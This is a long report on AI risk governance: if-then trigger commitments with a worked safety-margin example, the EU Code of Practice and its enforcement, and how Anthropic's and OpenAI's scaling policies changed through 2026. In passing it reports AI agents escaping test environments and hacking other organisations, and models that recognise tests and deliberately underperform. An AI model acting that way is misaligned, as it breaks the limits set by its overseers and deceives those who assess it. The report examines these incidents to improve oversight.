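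| 12 | 200 | 100 | | Safeguards ready |

With a trigger of 25, the company has a dangerous model and inadequate safeguards for four months. If it chooses 12.5 and the tests did measure the model's full ability, the safeguards are ready at least four months early. Having them early costs money, but for a pathogen hazard that is a much less serious mistake than having them late.

The company can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Testing every month instead of every two months would raise the trigger only from 12.5 to about 15. Cutting the time needed to build safeguards from six months to two would raise it to 25, so the company gains more by preparing safeguards in advance than by testing more often. If the company were willing to stop training as soon as a model reached the trigger, it would need to allow only for the two months between tests, and the trigger could be about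 35.

These figures all depend on the specialists' judgement that danger begins at 100. If it begins at 50, even a trigger of 12.5 could leave the safeguards four months late.

### The EU's acceptance rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, but its first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (MLex, 2025). Signing it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

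Commitment 4 of the Code deals with accepting risks. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define risk tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. These tiers must meet the following conditions:

- They describe what a model can do. The signatory may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk.
- Someone can measure whether a model has reached them.
- At least one tier is above the model's present level.

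The signatory must also explain why using the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If tiers don't suit a risk, the signatory may define another criterion, unless the risk is one of the four that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

A signatory must include a safety margin that accounts for three sources of uncertainty when it applies its criteria. The biology company's calculation covers two of them.

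| What the margin must allow for | The biology company's figure |
|---|---|
| Changes in the source of the risk, such as abilities gained after the assessment | Scores double every four months |
| Limits of the assessment, such as tests that understate ability | Tests may show only half of true ability |
| Safeguards that fail or that someone gets around | *k*, which the test score doesn't include |

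The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify its size. The company could therefore defend several triggers, and a reviewer would need to see the calculation to judge between them. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave the margin out.

Other parts of the Code also affect the calculation. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for designing, running and analysing most tests. If the biology company adds a month to its delay for testing, its trigger falls from 12.5 to about 10.5.

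Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they aren't acceptable, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again before going ahead.

The Code still requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, although a rating such as "moderate" is enough. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. For each model, they report to the EU's AI Office which conditions would invalidate their reasons for accepting the risks, and they update the report if one of them occurs.

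### How the EU enforces the rules

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For companies that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the Commission focuses on whether they follow it. The rules become enforceable for older models only in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

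The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations.

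Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says it has only requested information so far and is assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts research. The answer matters for if-then commitments because a dangerous capability will often appear first in a developer's own tests.

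The AI Office may also struggle to check what companies tell it. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter, three campaign groups and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results (described in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

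### Hazards that give no warning

A trigger must be observable before serious harm occurs. Harms that build up through many small incidents may have no such trigger, and the Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that noticing and reacting to them may work better than if-then commitments. Reliance on companion chatbots, for example, doesn't become harmful at any particular number of hours of use. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

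A company cannot write a specific trigger for a harm that nobody has imagined. Some responses to known threats would still help. For example, protecting a model's weights from theft makes many kinds of misuse harder. But for unforeseen harms, the company should rely mainly on being able to withdraw the product quickly.

### Models that recognise tests

The margin calculation assumed that the tests show at least half of a model's ability. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly could show any fraction of its ability. Samwald and colleagues class this behaviour as deception and require signatories to use methods that minimise it.

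A larger margin would not help much. If the company allowed for tests that show only a tenth of true ability, its trigger would fall to 2.5. Ordinary models might score above that, so the company would treat them as dangerous too, and the test would no longer distinguish them from models that are.

The company would do better to look for the deception itself. It can train the model further on the test tasks and see whether its score rises suspiciously fast, or hide some tests among ordinary work. If it still can't tell whether the model is holding back, it should treat the result as inconclusive. Inconclusive results may become more common. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

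### Sudden jumps in ability

The calculation also assumed that scores rise steadily. Suppose the company's latest model has a true ability of 20 and the next training run multiplies that by eight. The new model jumps to 160, past both the trigger and the dangerous level. If the company relied on the tests it runs every two months, it might use the model for weeks before finding out, and the safeguards would still be six months away.

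Companies should therefore test after events that can cause a jump, as well as at regular intervals. Under the Code, signatories run quick tests at points that they can define by the computing power used in training, the stage of development, or the users and tools a model has. The company should also keep each new model contained until it has the results. This prevents people from using the model in the meantime, though it doesn't make the safeguards arrive any sooner.

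### When the response does not exist

A model may reach the trigger before anyone knows how to carry out the response. When Karnofsky wrote the primer in 2024, nobody could make language models reliably refuse harmful requests without also making them refuse most harmless ones. A developer in this position should not release or even store the model.

That is also the most expensive result for the developer, which gives it a strong incentive to reinterpret the trigger or extend the deadline. If the commitment is voluntary, outsiders can do little about it. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he argues that if-then commitments will eventually need regulation and probably international agreement.

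Some commitments include an escape clause, which lets a company stop complying if a rival without similar commitments is close to building a more capable model. The clause prevents the least careful developer from gaining an advantage, but it weakens the commitment when competition is strongest. An escape clause is another trigger, so the company should state what evidence about the rival would activate it and who would decide.

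### What the register must say

The biology company's entry could look like this.

| Field | The biology company's entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A score of 12.5 on the test of laboratory skill |
| Test | The model attempts the tasks with all the tools users will have, after extra training to bring out its full ability |
| Margin | A factor of 8 below the dangerous level of 100: 4 for eight months of growth and 2 for tests that understate ability |
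| Frequency | Every two months, after each major training run, and before the model gains new tools |
| Response | Build stronger filters and better protection against theft; until they are ready, withhold any model that scores 50 or more |
| Deadline | Six months after the test that meets the trigger |
| Owner | The head of research carries out the response; the chief risk officer decides whether a model has met the trigger |
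| If the test is inconclusive | Treat the trigger as met and start the response; stop only if a repeat test clearly rules it out |

The response uses a score of 50 because a model that scores 50 may have a true ability of 100. The entry splits the owner's job between two people because a head of research has reasons to want the next model released. Samwald and colleagues similarly separate the managers who run research and products from the executive who monitors the risks.

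The company should recalculate the trigger whenever an assumption behind it changes. If the safeguards turn out to need eight months instead of six, the trigger falls from 12.5 to about 9, and a model that scored 10 in the last test has already met it.

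## How trigger commitments have held up at AI companies since 2023

The biology company's trigger looks firm, but the company has not yet had to withhold a finished model while a rival sells one. Real companies have faced choices of this kind since September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known set of if-then commitments. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times and keeps a changelog, so outsiders can see which promises Anthropic acted on and which it rewrote.

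### The 2023 promise and its first revision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Its central promise, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it, was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

The first version also required Anthropic to test its models every three months and keep a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger the response well before it became dangerous. After a year, the company checked its own compliance and found lapses, which it lists on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain had not designed its tests to establish the buffer.

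Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is trivial. But in October 2024 it loosened two of the rules it had broken. It extended the interval between tests to six months, and it replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates because it didn't think the science of evaluation could support a precise figure. A buffer matters more when tests are further apart. If abilities double every four months, as in the biology company's example, waiting three more months between tests requires a buffer about 1.7 times as large. Anthropic limited this effect by also testing after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that includes better algorithms as well as more chips.

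The same revision weakened a trigger for autonomy. Originally, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have required the next level of safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt only further tests and faster preparation. It said it had chosen the threshold while still learning about the threat, and now believed that such abilities didn't need the stronger safeguards. That may well be right, but Anthropic made this decision itself and would have had to pay for the safeguards.

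Another change made the policy stricter. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, rather than rely on tests chosen in advance, and it had to act if it couldn't make that case.

### May 2025: a trigger that led to action

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. The trigger for these safeguards was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had ruled this ability out for earlier models. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having established that the model had the ability.

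Anthropic's safeguards were close to ready by then. In October 2024 the company had published a plan for four layers: checks on who could use a model with fewer restrictions, filters that examine questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring of whole conversations, and a procedure for fixing newly discovered ways around the filters. When the trigger was reached, the company could add the safeguards and still release the model.

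Anthropic had also narrowed the standard eight days earlier. Version 2.2 no longer required the ASL-3 security measures to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that for this kind of weapon the danger came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to it. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic changed the standard just before it had to meet it, which gives outsiders reason to wonder whether the deadline prompted the argument.

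### The February 2026 rewrite

The next trigger, a model's ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, was harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was increasingly difficult and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A similar doubt had been enough to set off the response in May 2025, but this time Anthropic didn't treat the threshold as met. Its published report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work still covered much of what the threshold would have required.

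Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separated the steps Anthropic would take regardless of its competitors from those it recommended for the whole industry, and said that the company could not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

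Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. It worries that if one company pauses alone, the least careful developers will set the pace. It said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, had already argued in his 2024 primer that if-then commitments would eventually need regulation. On this view, a company's early policies can be useful even if it later weakens them, because legislators can borrow from them. There is some evidence that legislators have done this. According to GovAI, policies like Anthropic's provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

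The case against Anthropic's rewrite is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals keep going, because that is when pausing hurts the company most. If the promise lapses under those conditions, it adds little to what the company would have done anyway. Anthropic could also have kept the old rule and added a narrow exception, usable only when a less careful rival was close behind and the company had published its evidence. Instead it withdrew the general promise before the situation it feared had occurred.

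A company that uses an exception to its pause commitment has to explain itself at the time, when employees and regulators can still object. This makes the commitment more useful than an honest statement that the company won't pause alone, even if its wording is no better when everyone expects the company to use the exception.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's current policy appears to be its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It relies more on published reasoning than on automatic responses. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes what its models can do, how it has reduced the dangers and how much risk remains. The report must also include a risk-benefit determination explaining why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic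 says are not hard commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
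| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Delay as needed until its own protection matches or exceeds theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments don't cover the most worrying case, in which one careless competitor is close behind. The promise to delay also doesn't apply when Anthropic is unsure what competitors are doing, whereas in May 2025 uncertainty about what a model could do led the company to act. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it leaves that decision to its own discretion.

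Anthropic's policy has stricter rules for arguments about marginal risk, which can hide a rising total when each company compares itself with the others. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must also approve it. When Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on a marginal risk argument, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public. It promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms even if its own contribution is small. Readers can therefore see the total risk, but no level of total risk automatically stops a release.

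The reports bring back the disputes about likelihood that triggers were meant to avoid. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its case on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) with claims about likelihood. It calls severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely", partly on the basis of several claims that other possibilities are only "somewhat unlikely". Outside reviewers can usefully challenge each step, but people who disagree about the probabilities will also disagree about the conclusion.

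### A threshold that nobody can measure well

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining its current threshold for automating AI research, which is more demanding than the one it applied to Claude Opus 4.6. The threshold is met if the company has models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. In April 2026 the company had to clarify that "progress" meant improvement in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

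If the company's computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company must compare the new pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI helped much. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

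In July Anthropic revised the definition again, so that the threshold would not be met if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stayed level. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning it is hard to turn into something the company can measure.

The next Risk Report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from that version's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking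 they had not.

Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. Under the biology company's rule for inconclusive tests, the trigger would have counted as met in July, because the evidence did not clearly rule it out. Anthropic's current definition instead depends on whether the company has observed or expects the doubling.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Acting on expectations is sensible when the evidence arrives late, and the company had already told investors that it had sometimes noticed an acceleration only afterwards.

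Meeting the threshold has modest consequences under the policy. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It also aims for its internal testers to find more ways around its safeguards than its paid outside testers do. It had already reached a similar goal for its chemical and biological filters on 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop training. When it announced the determination, it was still "evaluating the implications".

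Outsiders can't easily check such a determination. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern may be genuine, but because of the redactions, readers have to trust either the company or the reviewers it chose.

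### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" could open new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must also cover its development. OpenAI applied the High threshold in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent with its High safeguards for biology. Like Anthropic two months earlier, it acted as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

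That version also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. This is close to the narrow exception Anthropic could have adopted.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". The company runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one, then plans a response and reviews the case for safety before release. It wrote in 2025 that whether it adopted these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. So none of the three companies has made a promise that clearly holds when its competitors are less careful.

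These policies also usually don't state how much risk the company will accept. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates them, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in December 2025. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and one of the most common gaps was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance. A threshold implies some tolerance for risk, but unless the company states it, nobody can tell whether a revised threshold allows more risk than the old one.

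### What caused the stops and delays of 2026

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work on advanced models. If written triggers were the main restraint on these companies, they should account for most of those decisions.

| Decision | What the company stopped or delayed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training, for two weeks | Incident |
| Anthropic, announced around the start of September | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Incidents |
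| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Incident |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed alignment tests; unclear whether it had set a pass mark in advance |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks | Discretion |
| Anthropic, 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Discretion, with a condition for resuming |

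The summer pauses followed attacks by the companies' own AI agents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that during an internal test, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic paused after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model still believed it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

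The incidents may not have been the only cause of the pauses. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary, and some people in the industry credited the letter. OpenAI's second pause is easier to explain because it followed the September escape in which the automatic shutdown failed.

GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. According to the report, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. If OpenAI had set those standards beforehand, a written trigger blocked a commercially important release. If staff judged the results case by case, the decision was a good use of discretion but a less reliable guide to what the company will do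 next time.

Anthropic's latest delay was discretionary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed the start of training from November to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic announced the delay 20 days after saying it had met its research-automation threshold, which may have influenced the decision, but its policy didn't require a delay.

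Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that safety measures keep up with development. The pause is closer to an if-then commitment because it has a condition for resuming releases, although a reader would need to know how much the filters must improve to tell when that condition is met.

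Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing development enough to manage it safely, but calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves later ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to a driver near a canyon in thick fog slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

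In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses his group's model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because smaller-scale research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. These forecasts are uncertain, and they leave out benefits other than delay. For example, the company could use the six weeks to fix a serious weakness in its security.

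### Why some triggers held and others changed

The triggers that companies acted on in 2025 called for responses they could already carry out. Anthropic and OpenAI both had filters they could add without cancelling a release. The promise that Anthropic withdrew could have forced it to stop development for an unknown period while its competitors continued. A company that wants its trigger to hold should therefore put most of its effort beforehand into making the response easier to carry out, a conclusion the biology company's margin calculation also supports.

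The biological triggers worked even though nobody had shown that the models were dangerous, because the companies applied them when they could not rule the danger out. Applying the research-automation threshold required a much harder judgement about cause and effect, and Anthropic was still revising the definition as its own estimate approached the limit.

Incidents prompted the clearest stops, because once a model has broken into another company's systems, nobody needs to argue about whether it can. But these incidents were small enough to learn from, and a company can't rely on the first AI-enabled epidemic being small. The companies turned what they learned into more automatic rules, such as OpenAI's half-hour limit for resolving serious alerts. Anthropic has built a system that blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape its test environment and ends the task. Such triggers have a good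 chance of lasting because a company loses very little by stopping one task.

This record comes mostly from two companies, and public pressure, competition and plans to sell shares all changed during the same period, so it isn't enough to show that any one feature makes a company keep to its triggers. A revision also doesn't always mean that a company has given in to pressure. Some of Anthropic's thresholds were poorly chosen, and keeping them would have been wasteful.

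Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of one-off decisions to slow down. Lifland's group favours limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, because they don't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe. A regulator could measure computing power more easily than danger, although a limit would also slow harmless research.

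The biology company can protect its own trigger without waiting for a regulator. It is most likely to regret its promise to withhold any model that scores 50 or more until stronger filters are ready, so it should start building those filters now. It should also restrict later changes to the trigger. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, but a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. The biology company could instead apply any change that loosens a trigger only to models it has not yet begun to train. It could then still correct a bad threshold, but could not use the change to release a model that had just crossed it.

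## Writing the register entry, and deciding when the criteria disagree

The biology company now has five sets of notes on one release but no decision. Its register needs a single entry that a reviewer can follow from the evidence to the decision. The usual form makes this difficult because its likelihood field accepts only a score from 1 to 5, so it can't record that nobody can estimate the likelihood.

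### Why a score of 3 does not mean "don't know"

An assessor who can't estimate a likelihood may enter a 3 because it looks neutral. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists the five likelihood bands in Britain's National Risk Register: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. If the company used these bands for the yearly chance of a human-caused outbreak, a 3 would mean 1% to 5%. About three-quarters of the people Parry and colleagues surveyed gave 1% or less. A score of 1 or 2 would be closer to most of their forecasts but would hide how widely those forecasts varied.

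Multiplying the likelihood score by a severity score can mislead too. A likelihood of 4 and a severity of 2 give the same product as a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 4. But on the British scale, a likelihood score of 4 means a probability about 25 times as high as a score of 2, while the severity scale only ranks impacts. In two online experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland and colleagues found that risk matrices, which plot likelihood against severity, were not always better than plain text. People understood the matrices better when the labels grew as fast as the quantities did (1, 5, 25, 125, 625).

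The best-known mathematical criticism of these matrices is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). It showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. If more severe hazards tend to be rarer, the ratings can be worse than random.

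Even a two-by-two matrix shows the problem. It rates a hazard low if frequency and severity are both low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity.

| Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Risk (severity × frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

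The hazard rated low carries four times the risk of the other. In this example, every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that severe hazards are often rare because people have worked to prevent them. They tested Cox's argument on infections from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix did not rate any real infection above another that posed a larger risk. Such reversals appeared only when they added data points generated from the same trend. They advise using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

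This is reasonable advice for hazards with good records, because people can use the records to spot a bad rating. Nobody has such records for the pathogen hazard, so a bad rating could go unnoticed for years.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most capable models, still accepts a risk matrix as an estimate. The biology company can give the regulator a matrix without basing its decision on it.

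### Fields that every entry needs

In place of the score, the company should enter the range it recorded when it stopped using the numerical method, and it should rate the evidence. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) distinguishes uncertainty about an event from weakness in the evidence about it. A 50% chance that a coin lands heads rests on excellent evidence, but a 50% chance that a new safeguard holds may be little more than a guess.

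They describe a scheme, which Roger Flage and Terje Aven introduced in 2009, for rating the evidence by four conditions:

- The assumptions are very reasonable.
- There is plenty of reliable data.
- Experts broadly agree.
- People understand the process well and have models that predict it accurately.

The evidence counts as strong only if all four conditions hold, and as weak if any one clearly fails. One later version counts it as weak only if all four fail, so a hazard with no data and no working model could receive a middling rating because the experts agreed. The company should use the original rule and list the conditions that fail, so readers can also see what research might help.

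*Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* (Aven, 2017) argues that risk matrices and similar tools need to reflect the state of knowledge better. But ratings of knowledge are also judgements. *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile* (Taarup, 2025) calls for more debate about how well these ratings work in national risk reports.

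Whichever criterion the company uses, the entry needs the eight fields below.

| Field | What to write | An answer that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| State of knowledge, and why | The range, the missing facts and the evidence conditions that fail | "Likelihood: 3" |
| Criterion, and why | The rule, its requirement or limits, and the date someone fixed them | "Expert judgement" |
| Decision | The chosen option and the rejected ones | "Accepted" |
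| Conditions | What must stay true, and what happens if it doesn't | "Continue to monitor" |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and what would have to be true for them to be right | "Discussed at length" |
| Who accepted it | A person or body with the power to refuse | "The safety team" |
| Expiry date | The day the permission ends unless someone renews it | "Review periodically" |
| Return to numbers | The evidence that would make an estimate good enough to use | "When we have more data" |

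An expiry date works better than a review date because the activity has to stop if nobody renews the permission, whereas a missed review may have no consequence. Six months is a sensible maximum for an AI model. Companies that follow the EU Code must generally update their reports on their most capable models at least that often, and sooner after a serious incident, a near miss or a material change in what a model can do.

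The register should also show how the entry changed over time, so that no one can raise a limit without leaving a record. Ziosi and colleagues recommend recording the scope and assumptions behind each risk, how people identified it, and every later version.

### Comparing the five criteria

The company should choose a criterion partly based on which facts it can obtain. The effort column gives rough guesses that assume the company already employs suitable specialists.

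| Criterion | Facts it requires | Output | Effort | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary test | A credible mechanism for serious harm, and reasons why nobody can assess the risk in time | Grounds to refuse or restrict an option | Days or weeks | The precaution causes harms that the same rule forbids |
| Robust decision-making | Options, ranges, a model that links them, and a requirement | The conditions under which each option fails | Hours with a simple formula, months with a detailed simulation | The analyst leaves out the futures that matter |
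| Info-gap analysis | An estimate, an error model and a requirement | The error each option can bear | Hours | The estimate is too poor a place to start |
| Reversibility and containment | Detection and halt times, speed of spread, and results of recovery drills | Whether the company can undo or limit a mistake | Days for each drill, repeated | The harm is complete before anyone notices |
| If-then commitment | A measurable trigger, a margin and a workable response | An action that begins at a stated observation | Months to prepare, then regular tests | A model jumps past the trigger, or the company rewrites it |

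A company with little more than a credible mechanism can use only the precautionary test. If it can also defend ranges or an estimate, it can compare options. Reversibility and triggers both depend on a response that works, so they are of little use after release if the company can't withdraw its product. Companies can't yet choose among these criteria by track record, because the suitability of robust decision-making and similar techniques for frontier AI is largely untested, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

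### The completed entry

If the model scored 8 in its latest test of laboratory skill, the biology company could write the entry below for the pathogen hazard. As before, *u* is the yearly misuse harm with open weights, and *k* is how much more the safeguards leak than planned.

| Field | The biology company's entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model gives someone the help they need to start an epidemic |
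| Severity | Many deaths, which nobody can reverse |
| Owner | Head of research |
| Options | A, publish the weights; B, monitored interface; C, vetted users only; D, no release; and a staged release that starts with C |
| State of knowledge, and why | Uncertainty: the outcome is clear but its likelihood is not. *k* × *u* could lie anywhere from 50 to 4,000. All four evidence conditions fail, and no trial can measure how many people would try |
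| Criterion, and why | Remove any option that the company can't withdraw or that lacks the safeguards its test score calls for, then take the most robust one at a net result of at least 20 a year. The specialists can offer an estimate but no probabilities. The board fixed this rule on 12 January, and analysts ran the figures on 19 January |
| Decision | The staged release, which starts with C. The company rejects A, B and D for now, and will reconsider B after a year of use |
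| Conditions | The weights stay private. Staff test the model every two months and before it gains new tools. At a score of 12.5 they start building stronger safeguards, and they withhold any model that scores 50 or more until those are ready. If a drill takes longer than five minutes to cut off access, the company admits no new users until it passes another |
| Dissent | The head of product prefers B, and thinks there is less than a 3.5% chance that *u* is 200 or more. An outside biologist prefers D, and says that no commercial benefit justifies adding to the risk of an epidemic |
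| Who accepted it | The board's risk committee, on 2 February |
| Expiry date | 2 August. All access ends that day unless the committee renews it |
| Return to numbers | Every estimate of *k* × *u* that an informed person will defend falls in a range where the same option is best: below 267 for B, from 267 to 800 for C, or above 800 for D |

The limits in the last field follow from the company's formula once it has excluded A. At 267, B and C both yield about 26.7, and at 800, C yields nothing. The company can return to the numerical method without a precise estimate. If new evidence limited *k* × *u* to between 300 and 700, estimates could still differ by a factor of more than two, but C would be the best option throughout that range.

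The dissent field records two kinds of disagreement. The head of product made a claim about likelihood, and the committee can ask for evidence of it. The biologist made a moral claim, which better data on misuse might never settle. If the committee had written only that "two people disagreed", whoever renews the entry in August wouldn't know which argument to reopen.

### Five verdicts on one release

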